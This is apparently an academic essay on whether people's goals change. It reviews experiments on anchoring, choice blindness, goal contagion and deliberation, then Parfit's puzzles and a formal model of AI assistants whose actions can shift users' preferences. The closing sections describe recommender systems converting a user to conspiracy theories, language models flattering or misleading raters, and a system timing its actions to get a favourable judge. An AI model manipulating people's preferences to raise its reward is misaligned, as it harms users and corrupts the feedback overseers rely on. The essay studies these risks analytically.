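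On this view, designers can't just add cooperation to the list of goals they give an AI system, because the effects depend on how people and institutions respond, which designers can't find out by examining one system at a time. A method that starts from goals people already have will also tend to overlook what cooperation does while they are still forming, specifying or changing them. If Mara and Tom had each sent an assistant to negotiate in March, they might both have been satisfied with a split agreed within seconds. But Mara would not have told Tom about the neighbour, and they would have had no reason to spend their Saturdays together.

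The claims about damage are conjectures so far, and not all the examples support them. The trading pits favoured people who were tall and loud, while electronic exchanges are open to many who could never have traded in a pit. Cooperation is also not always good, as Bratman's example of the raiders shows. The argument avoids that difficulty by valuing only cooperation that supports a fair society, but it then needs an account of fairness to identify such cooperation. Its more modest conclusion, that we should look at what people used to do for each other before handing it to a machine, seems right.

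### Terms that change what people want

The terms people live under affect what they come to want. This is a general problem for the view, and technology is one example of it. Rawls thought economic systems shape people's future wants as well as satisfying their present ones. Sugden's criterion does not cover such effects because it leaves out what people want. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of psychological findings.

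In an example that Sugden adapts from a critique by Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, a hypermarket opens near a small German town. Some residents fear its effect on their preferences and want to stay away, but they can't resist the prices. Its customers' tastes may also spread to residents who never shop there. Sugden concedes that he says little about the first possibility in his book and does not consider the second. He also grants that the same people might vote to protect the town's small shops and then drive to the hypermarket, and he doesn't regard either preference as more authoritative.

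The residents could also agree on terms about this, such as a planning rule that limits the size of shops. People who foresee an influence can therefore use agreed terms to guard against it, much as Mara and Tom could agree to wait a month before either laid asphalt. But to decide whether they need the rule, the residents would have to know what sort of change to expect. Someone who comes to prefer the hypermarket may have acquired a new goal, or may only have found out that its bread is better than she thought.

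## Do goals change, or only beliefs about how to reach them?

In June, Tom cancels the asphalt. He may have a new goal, or he may only have learned that parking didn't serve the goal he already had. Or perhaps he never had a firm view and would have answered differently on another day. The view that cooperation serves goals people already have mostly explains such changes as new beliefs about how to reach those goals. The views on which people acquire values or form goals together depend on the goals themselves changing.

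What Tom does can't settle the matter. In a standard model of choice, a person picks the option a with the highest value of

Σ p(o | a) U(o) + ε

where p(o | a) is how likely he thinks outcome o is if he takes that option, U(o) is how much he values that outcome, and ε is random error. Suppose parking is worth 10 to Tom, and a garden is worth 2 if the neighbour never uses it and 14 if she does. In March he thinks there is one chance in four that she would, so the garden is worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 14, or 5, and he prefers parking. If he learns that the chance is really three in four, the garden rises to 11 and he changes his mind. But it also rises to 11 if the chance stays at one in four and he comes to care about her so much that a garden she uses is worth 38 to him. And if parking and the garden had been worth 10 and 9.8 from the start, a small error on either day could have reversed his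 choice.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can narrow the possible explanations by holding information constant. If people change their minds without learning anything new about the options, new beliefs about the options can't be the reason. Researchers can also ask again some weeks later, since random answers go back and forth but a new goal should last for a while. This doesn't rule out a new belief, which may last just as long. Researchers can also try to measure what people want separately from what they choose, for instance by asking what they hope for or by seeing what they do once the original reason for a choice has gone.

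They also need a comparison group, because people's answers shift somewhat even when nothing has happened to change them. A conversation or an experiment has changed something only if answers shift more than they would have without it.

### Prices that follow a random number

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it at the moment of choice rather than retrieving it from a stored ranking. Economists have traditionally assumed that preferences are stored. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences mainly when they are unfamiliar with what they are choosing.

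The best-known evidence for construction comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so students had a reason to be honest. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 from those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent of students priced the keyboard above a trackball, so their prices were in a sensible order even though the level was arbitrary.

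Students might have taken the number as information about a keyboard they had never used. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which people could sample completely. In one experiment, 90 students heard the noise and said whether they would listen to five minutes of it for an amount taken from the first three digits of their social security number. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for several durations. Those with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76. Afterwards they ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. The number had no detectable effect on the ranking. It changed the price the students put on the noise but not, as far as this measure shows, how much they disliked it compared with other things.

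The same three researchers argued in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one of their studies, they asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. When both groups learned that the reading was free, about a third of the first group wanted to attend, compared with fewer than a tenth of the second.

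Other researchers have had mixed success repeating the experiment on consumer products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) compared it with two close replications and ran their own in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. The table covers the four products most similar across the studies, though the Swedish study by Bergman and colleagues included only two of them. A ratio of 1 means that people with high and low numbers offered the same amount.

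| Study | Participants | Average offer in the top fifth ÷ average offer in the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | 2.16 to 3.46 |
| Bergman and colleagues (2010) | 116 | 2.11 and 2.68 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) | 78 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 | 1.26 to 1.81 |

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis concluded in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* that the anchoring effect was very weak for ordinary goods and absent for lotteries. Yoon and colleagues suspected that differences in procedure explained the disagreement between studies, but the effect hardly varied with how they recruited students, where the anchor number came from or what they said the exercise was for. When they combined the studies, they still found an effect and no sign that publication bias had produced it. The effect was larger when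 the anchor was a price people might plausibly pay.

Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiments, and the Nottingham School of Economics describes their results as pointing to a more modest effect. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that these results were entirely consistent with the original and that Maniadis and his colleagues were wrong to call their replication a failure. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of all kinds of numerical judgement, reports a large average effect, but much of that research concerns matters of fact, such as the length of a river, and not what people want. Arbitrary numbers probably do influence the prices people are willing to pay, but by less than the 2003 experiment suggested.

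### Explaining a choice one did not make

Asking people why they chose as they did is an obvious way to find out whether their goals have changed, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) gave researchers a reason to be careful with the answers in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

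Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including people who claimed only afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants were no better at noticing when the two faces were less alike. Most explained a choice they had not made, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices.

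Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. The same group later switched jams and teas that people had just tasted, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Many other experiments have produced the effect, but its interpretation is less certain. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues report evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people detect some swaps without reporting them.

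Choice blindness shows that a person's explanation of a choice, even a sincere and fluent one, is weak evidence of what moved them. If Tom says in September that he had wanted a garden all along, he may be right, or he may be making sense of a garden he already has. The finding does not show that people have no preferences, since someone can prefer one face to another, forget which she picked, and pick it again tomorrow.

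Later experiments found that people's preferences changed after the trick. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues let people choose a second time between the same faces, and after a swap people more often picked the face they had originally rejected. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of people's answers to a political questionnaire and asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants' views moved towards those answers, although they had learned nothing about the policies and had only been misled about their own views. Some of the shift remained a week later.

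### Coming to like what one chose

In 1956, long before the experiments with swapped photographs, Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate household products such as toasters. He then let each of them choose one of two products to keep, and asked them to rate everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had similar ratings at first. Hundreds of later experiments used this design, which researchers call the free-choice paradigm. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something attractive, and reduce the discomfort by deciding that it was not so attractive.

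In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen identified a flaw in the design. Suppose a student likes the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, but her ratings are imprecise and she first gives both a 5. She will probably choose the toaster because she likes it more, which reveals a difference that her first ratings missed. Her second ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4. If they are exactly 6 and 4, the gap between them will have grown by 2 points even though her liking for the two items has not changed.

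Chen and Risen tested this by asking some participants to rate the options twice and choose only afterwards. The option they later chose still rose in the second rating compared with the other, and the choice could not have caused this because they had not yet made it. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers must subtract the shift in this group from the shift among people who choose between the two ratings. Decades of results lacked this correction and so were compatible with perfectly stable preferences.

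The effect remains, at a moderate size, in studies designed to avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 such studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the flaw in a different way. They told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read consciously, and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only nonsense characters, so the choice could not have reflected any liking for the destinations. Participants' ratings of the destination they thought they had chosen still rose afterwards, but did not rise when a computer chose for them. In a 2012 study of ordinary choices between holidays, Sharot and colleagues found that the change in ratings was still measurable two and a half to three years later.

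These results are the strongest laboratory evidence that preferences really change. Participants learned nothing new about the destinations, and the shift lasted for years, so it wasn't just random answering. But the choices were mostly between things that people liked about equally. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarize the research as showing that choosing changes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with, partly through learning and inference. Someone who has chosen Greece over Thailand may look for good things about Greece and find some. She probably still wants a pleasant holiday and has only changed her mind about which country would provide one.

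### Catching a goal from other people

In the free-choice experiments, people change their own preferences by choosing, whereas Mara and Tom influenced each other. One simple way this could happen is that seeing someone pursue a goal makes an observer more likely to pursue it too, as Henk Aarts, Peter Gollwitzer and Ran Hassin proposed in *Goal Contagion* (2004). In one of their experiments, some Dutch students read about a young man who spends a month working on a farm before his holiday, which implies that he wants to earn money. Others read that he does volunteer work instead. All of them then did a computer task, knowing that if time remained they could go on to another task in which they might earn money. Those who had read about the farm worked faster.

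Another experiment used a story about a man trying to spend the night with a woman he meets in a bar. Men who read it made more effort to help a woman afterwards, but not if the man in the story was already committed to someone else. So people seem to resist adopting a goal when someone pursues it in an unacceptable way.

Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2021) combined 48 effects from studies with 4,751 participants. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, but they found signs that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished. One method of correcting for this halved the estimate to 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.32, so the true effect could be zero. Even if the effect is real, it probably isn't goal formation, because students who read about a farm already want money, and the story may only remind them of this for a few minutes. An experiment on Tom's kind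 of change would have to give people a goal they did not have before and check on them much later.

### Village councils and girls' aspirations

A natural experiment in India comes closer, because it lasted for years and concerned what people wanted from their lives. Since 1993, Indian law has required that a third of village councils be led by a woman, and in West Bengal officials pick those councils at random at each election. The villages that get a woman leader therefore don't differ systematically from the others beforehand. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and Petia Topalova used this lottery in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), collecting 8,453 surveys from adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages.

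Researchers asked parents what they wanted for their children, and adolescents what they wanted for themselves, in education, age at marriage and work. In villages that had never been required to have a woman leader, parents had lower ambitions for girls than for boys, and girls had lower ambitions for themselves than boys did. In villages where a lottery had assigned a woman leader for two election cycles, this gap in ambitions was 25 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents. In these villages, the gap between girls' and boys' actual education also disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores.

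The study measured aspirations directly rather than inferring them from choices. It also found that behaviour changed in line with the girls' answers, so it is unlikely that they had merely learned what to tell an interviewer. Its weakness for the present question is that seeing a woman in charge also teaches girls what women can do. A girl who always wanted an interesting job, but thought such jobs were not for women, could raise her aspirations just by correcting that belief. Beaman and colleagues found no improvement in young women's job opportunities, which makes it less likely that girls were responding to new jobs. They concluded that the leaders mostly served as role models, but a role model can still change a girl's beliefs about what she could do or what her parents would allow.

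The girls may also have come to want something new. Tom had to be able to picture himself in a garden before he could want one. Similarly, a girl who has never seen a woman run a meeting may not want to run one at all, rather than wanting to but thinking it hopeless. The survey can't separate these possibilities. Other researchers can't simply repeat the study, because it depended on a national law and several years of village life. Evidence from other kinds of role model is relevant but would not replicate it.

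### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls are a more controlled way to see how conversation affects people's views. The political scientist James Fishkin designed them to find out what the public would think under good conditions for thinking. Organizers invite a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small moderated groups and question experts. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after.

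In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats became less keen on some ambitious spending programmes, such as a government bond for every newborn child.

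The control group rules out a general shift in opinion that week. But the weekend was designed to inform participants, so we can't tell from it whether their goals changed. A Republican who wanted an orderly and fair immigration system may have decided that sending people home first would not produce one. He may also have met someone whose family the policy would split up, and started to care about something he had ignored. The same difficulty arose with Tom and his neighbour, where learning a fact and coming to care about a person happened in one conversation.

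Some of the effects lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that a year later participants voted differently from the control group. They attributed this to greater political engagement, which could mean that some people came to care about politics in a way they had not before. If so, the more lasting change was in what people cared about rather than in their opinions on the issues they had gathered to discuss.

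In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean asked instead whether discussion changes the structure of a group's preferences, even if people still disagree. Suppose Mara, Tom and a third resident, Asha, vote on the plot before anyone has talked.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
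|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Parking | Split | Garden |
| Mara | Split | Garden | Parking |
| Asha | Garden | Parking | Split |

A majority prefers parking to the split, another prefers the split to the garden, and another prefers the garden to parking. Because of this cycle, whichever option wins, two of the three people would have preferred a different one. The cause is Asha's ranking. If the options are in a line from parking through the split to the garden, Tom and Mara each have a first choice and like options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Asha likes both ends better than the middle. If she comes to rank the split second, her preferences become single-peaked too, and the split beats each alternative by two votes to one, even though all three people still have different rankings.

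List and colleagues measured how close a group is to this condition by the largest share of its members whose preferences are single-peaked along one line. Here the share rises from two thirds to one. Across a number of deliberative polls, it tended to rise after discussion. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned the most. Participants did not generally come to agree more about what to do. In a related experiment in New Haven, Farrar and colleagues (2010) varied the order in which groups discussed two local issues, to separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the rest of the event. Discussion clearly affected views about sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about, but only slightly affected views about expanding the airport, which was already controversial.

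A defender of stable goals can easily explain this as a change in beliefs. Asha may have changed her ranking because she thought half a garden was useless until Mara showed her a plan for one. People who learned more also changed more, which supports this explanation. But the results also suggest that many people start without a definite ranking on issues that are new to them. Discussion may then help them specify what they want, as it did for Irene's family, rather than correct a ranking they already had.

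### Moral answers that vary from day to day

All these studies look for the effect of a number, a choice or a conversation. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's answers vary when researchers simply ask the same question again. They asked which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and chose this question because researchers have proposed training AI systems on people's answers to it. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including life years gained, dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

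Participants had up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognize them. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were more consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when the features conflicted.

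If noise makes someone depart from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers will conflict 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, of the time. A researcher who asked such people once before a conversation and once after it would see almost a third of them give a different answer, even if the conversation had no effect.

The measure also can't distinguish a change of mind from wavering. One participant may choose patient A six times and then patient B four times, while another may switch unpredictably between them and end up with the same totals. Both depart from their usual answer 40 per cent of the time, but only the first seems to have revised her view.

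Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how heavily that person weighed each feature. A person's models were slightly less similar the further apart in time the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Pure noise should not make the models differ more after a week than after a day, so there was probably some real drift, though it was small on average. Some people relied on fewer features over time, while others kept using many features but changed the weights a good deal. A third group gave inconsistent answers, but their overall approach stayed much the same.

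Even these patterns don't show why a person's choices changed. Someone who starts by weighing eight features and ends by weighing two may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of the questions. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system ought to follow her later answers in the first case and perhaps not in the second. They conclude that researchers can't distinguish the two cases from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. That seems right, although choice blindness shows that reasons need checking too. The study also covered only two weeks of hypothetical decisions by people with no responsibility for patients, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over years.

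### What a defender of stable goals can absorb

The studies meet the requirements for evidence to very different degrees.

| Finding | Did information about the options stay the same? | How long did the effect last? | Did researchers measure goals apart from choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored prices for noise | Yes | Measured within one session | Yes, by ranking annoyances, and found no change |
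| Liking what one chose | Yes | Up to three years | Only as ratings of the options |
| Goal contagion | Mostly | Measured within minutes | No |
| Women leaders | No | Present after two election cycles | Yes, by asking about aspirations |
| Deliberative polls | No | A year, for voting | Partly |
| Repeated moral judgements | Yes | Small drift over up to two weeks | Only through models of choices |

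The anchoring results do little to undermine the idea that people have stable ends. The students disliked the noise to much the same degree whatever their anchor number, and nearly all of them wanted the keyboard more than the trackball. But they seem to have lacked a definite rate for trading these things for money. This is a problem for assistance games, which assume that the human knows such rates from the start. If many of these rates do not exist until someone asks about them, the robot's questions may help create the rates it is trying to learn. A follower of Hume can accept all this, because he claims only that reasoning starts from desires, and desires can exist without exact exchange rates.

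He can also explain most of the deliberative poll results, since participants received a lot of information and mainly judged policies, which are means. He has nothing to explain about goal contagion if the true effect is close to zero, and if it isn't, he can say that the stories reminded people of goals they already had. The unstable moral judgements partly support him, because they show that apparent changes of mind are sometimes only noise. But they also weaken his position where people waver over hard cases for weeks, because those people may have no settled preference.

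The village study is harder for him to explain. He can say that girls in West Bengal always wanted interesting and independent lives, and learned that these were possible. That must be true of some girls, but he would also have to attribute the wish to girls who had never expressed it and might have denied having it. Such a wish, like Stigler and Becker's stable tastes, is general enough to fit almost any change.

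Preference change through choosing is the hardest case for him to explain, because nothing participants learned about the destinations accounts for it. He might answer that they learned about themselves, inferring from their choice of Greece that they must have preferred it. But that is a belief about what they want, not about how to get it. In the experiment with nonsense characters, the belief was also mistaken, since participants had no such preference to discover. If a person mistakenly concludes that she prefers Greece and goes on preferring it for three years, the mistake has given her a preference she didn't have. So preferences can change without better information. The experiments don't show that final ends change this way, because a holiday in Greece is usually a means to some further end, or one of several ways of specifying that end.

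The research has not yet tested a case like Tom's love of the garden. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values, and most of the experiments concern the first two. To test whether final ends change, someone who thinks they are stable would have to say in advance which underlying goal a person has, and predict that she will return to her old choice if the new one stops serving that goal. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to spend a year working on either a garden or a workshop for a disabled neighbour, and ask them beforehand what they hope to get from it. At the end of the year, the neighbour moves away. Volunteers who only wanted to help her should stop coming, and those who wanted company or an absorbing hobby should be willing to swap projects. If both groups are equally reluctant to swap and keep working on their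 own projects, a goal they shared at the start will not easily explain why.

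## Which goals should a helper serve when earlier and later goals conflict?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade, and when he inherits, he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise. She thinks that only the man she promised could release her, and that he no longer exists.

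The puzzle in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) is whether a promise attaches to a person or to a self. Parfit's theory of persons gives the wife some support. Palmer's *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment* describes the theory as holding that a person consists only of certain mental and physical states and the relations between them. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argued that these relations come in degrees. When the psychological connection between a man at twenty-five and the same man at fifty is weak, we may treat the later self much as we would someone else, and the earlier self's commitments may bind the later self less.

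This helps the wife less than it seems to. If the older man is so different from his younger self that he can't release her from her promise, the younger man may also have had no right to give away the older man's land.

The peasants complicate the case because they would benefit from her refusal whatever she owes her husband. Suppose the young man had despised socialism, made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and then become a socialist. Many people who sided with the younger man in Parfit's version would now side with the older one. If so, they were comparing the two sets of ideals, and it didn't matter to them which came first. Choosing between the ideals is reasonable when other people's livelihoods are at stake, but a helper who always did so would be imposing her own view of what people should want.

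### Now, then, later or a mixture

The simplest rule is to serve the goals a person has now. In March, Tom's friend promised to help him get parking spaces, but in June he stopped wanting them. She can ask whether he still wants her help, and he can release her from the promise because it was for his benefit. Hardly anyone would say she should act on what he wanted in March instead.

Always serving a person's present goals works badly for people who expect to waver and ask for help in advance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. If the assistant does so because that is her present goal, her first request was pointless.

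Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not, which helps explain why Alice's case is harder than Tom's. Someone who wants to go swimming when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Tom's wish for parking was probably conditional in this way, but Alice and the nobleman both asked for help knowing they might later change their minds. Even so, a helper should not always keep serving an unconditional desire after the person has changed their mind. A ten-year-old boy may sincerely vow to live in a tree house forever, but nobody should hold him to that at thirty.

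A helper could also serve a person's later goals, as parents do when they insist on swimming lessons because the child will be glad of them. This can work if the helper doesn't influence those later goals. Otherwise, the helper can make almost any choice turn out to have been right. For example, Alice's assistant might learn in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but the result might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

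Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people give some weight to their past, present and future selves together. Each self assigns a utility to every option, and the person ranks an option a by the weighted sum

V(a) = w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where the weights add up to one. This has the same form as Harsanyi's sum, with one person's selves in place of different people. Pettigrew is concerned with people's own decisions, but a helper could use the same formula. Suppose the young nobleman assigns 10 to giving the land away and 0 to keeping it, while the older one assigns 3 and 9. With equal weights, giving it away scores 6.5 and keeping it 4.5, so his wife should refuse. If the older man gets three quarters of the weight, the scores are 4.75 and 6.75, and she should consent.

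The proposal fits the sense that both men have some claim on her. The main objection is that someone has to set the weights, and a person's selves may disagree about those too. The young man might choose equal weights, while the older man might give himself three quarters of the weight. Both could then apply the proposal correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Carroll and colleagues point out that even reasonable weights may lead to inconsistent plans if a person reassesses them at each decision. If the present self always sets the weights, the proposal becomes a more generous version of the rule that the present self decides.

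Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and utilities are separate. How much a person wants to defer to a future self he would hate to become seems to be part of what he already wants. The sum also makes sense only if both selves' utilities are on the same scale. If the older nobleman expressed the same feelings in numbers twice as large, 6 and 18, equal weights would favour keeping the land by 9 to 8.

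### A model in which the helper can change the goal

Carroll and colleagues state the problem formally in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made step by step.) Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, also worked on the original assistance game, in which chance fixes the human's goal, θ, before the first move. The new model instead has a rule by which the goal can change:

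T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′, and the person from θ to θ′, when the AI system takes action a. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which can score any step, including steps that occur while the person has a different θ.

In this model, θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including beliefs and moods. A change in θ could therefore mean that Tom's goal changed or that only his beliefs did. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to call a change in beliefs alone a change of reward, but they expect that existing methods of learning rewards won't distinguish the two.

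Every θ can score every step, so something outside the model has to determine which one to use. This is not a problem if one course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, an AI system can at each step either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Each step at which the system influences him scores −100 by his original preferences, even if he already believes the theories, and +100 by his altered ones. An appendix gives rewards for inaction in a mathematically identical case, +10 by the original preferences and −100 by the altered ones. The table shows the total reward if the system influences Bob at every step, followed by the total if it never does.

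| Preferences that judge each step | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the time | −100 or 10 | 0 or 20 | 100 or 30 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 or 10 | 200 or 20 | 300 or 30 |
| Those he started with | −100 or 10 | −200 or 20 | −300 or 30 |

If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, influencing him scores -100 at the first step, because he still has his original preferences. The second step scores +100 by his altered preferences, so the total is 0, still less than the 20 from inaction. After the third step the total is 100, compared with 30 from inaction. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore influence him. (Some of the paper's appendix tables put the threshold earlier, which doesn't fit these numbers.) Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close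 to this criterion, because they treat each click as a reward, and each click reflects the preferences the user has by then.

Judging by Bob's final preferences favours converting him immediately. The first step is judged by the preferences it produces, so Bob's original objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues say the usual way of training language models on human ratings has something in common with this, because an answer may already have flattered or misled a rater by the time she scores it.

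Using Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then recovers by chance, it will try to convert him again, because the Bob it first met would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again periodically may not help, because the converted Bob may just say he wants to stay as he is.

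### Can the two Bobs share a scale?

Carroll and colleagues argue that giving the original Bob larger numbers would not settle the conflict. A critic could say that the example works only because his numbers are too small, and that if he really dreads being converted, he should score it at −1,000. A system that used his preferences at the time would then leave him alone for longer. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his numbers in the same way, and the two could keep raising them forever.

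They also give an example in which a person's original and altered selves both prefer inaction to influence. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered self scores them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving the person alone earns 5 + 5, or 10, whereas influencing him first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25, or 25. The system therefore changes him against the wishes of both selves, only because the altered self gives both options higher scores.

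The numbers are supposed to represent what the person wants the system to do, so this result is a strong reason not to judge each step by the person's preferences at that moment. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters might welcome the result if the numbers measured happiness instead.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also score each round by the human's preference in that round, but the problem doesn't arise for them because their assistant can't affect those preferences.

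### Serving a goal and changing the person

A system serving initial goals can change people, even though it gains nothing by altering preferences that it will never consult. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. But if he does become a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

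If the assistant serves Derek's initial preferences, it should get him writing and keep him at it, even though each further step scores −10 by the preferences he would then have. The assistant changes Derek as a side effect of giving him what he asked for, then disregards his new wish to stop. Carroll and colleagues show that serving initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad by the preferences people have at the time.

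It is less clear that the assistant serves Derek badly at the beginning. He said that poetry mattered more to him than happiness, so his unhappiness alone doesn't show that he got something he didn't want. It would be different if he came to think that the poems weren't worth writing. An assistant following the rule would treat both cases alike and keep him at his desk for years. A friend who had encouraged Derek to write would at some point let him give up, and would want to know why.

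### Eight criteria

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for choosing whose preferences count. Some rely on a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. The last two columns show what each criterion recommends over several steps when Bob starts out sceptical and Derek starts out wanting to be a poet.

| Criterion | What judges each step | Bob | Derek |
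|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Preferences at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Preferences at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, but stop at the last step |
| Initial | Preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Preferences he would have had by then under the baseline | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Preferences at that step, with no departure from the baseline allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
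| Myopic | Preferences at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All preferences he could come to have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under the final criterion, the system stops at the last step with Derek so that he is ambitious again in time to judge. A system might go this far to arrange for a favourable judge.

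The natural shifts criterion improves on the initial one because it allows for people changing their minds on their own. But it takes the baseline as its standard, so a helper that follows it can't help someone develop better preferences than he would have reached alone. The constrained criterion is stricter and rules out any effect on how preferences develop, which would make a tutor or a therapist useless. Both criteria also require a definition of doing nothing. This is easy to define in Bob's case, but a news feed has to show its stories in some order, and researchers disagree about whether to compare it with newest first, random order or no feed at all.

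No planning horizon is safe in every case. Bob's system needs three steps to benefit from converting him, so a system that ignores the future would have no reason to do it. But that system would keep using misleading headlines that win clicks now, even though they may leave readers disillusioned later. Avoiding this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning, according to Carroll and colleagues. Planning further ahead, however, gives a system more time for the gains from changing someone to outweigh the initial loss.

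The privileged criterion covers informed preferences, including Brandt's and Yudkowsky's versions. This criterion is fine if the designer picks the right preferences, but the other criteria were meant to settle which ones are right. Even the right preferences may lead to changes like Derek's.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can work, and they support this with a case that has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has more energy, she scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana, and few would let the other system convert Bob, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat both cases the same way.

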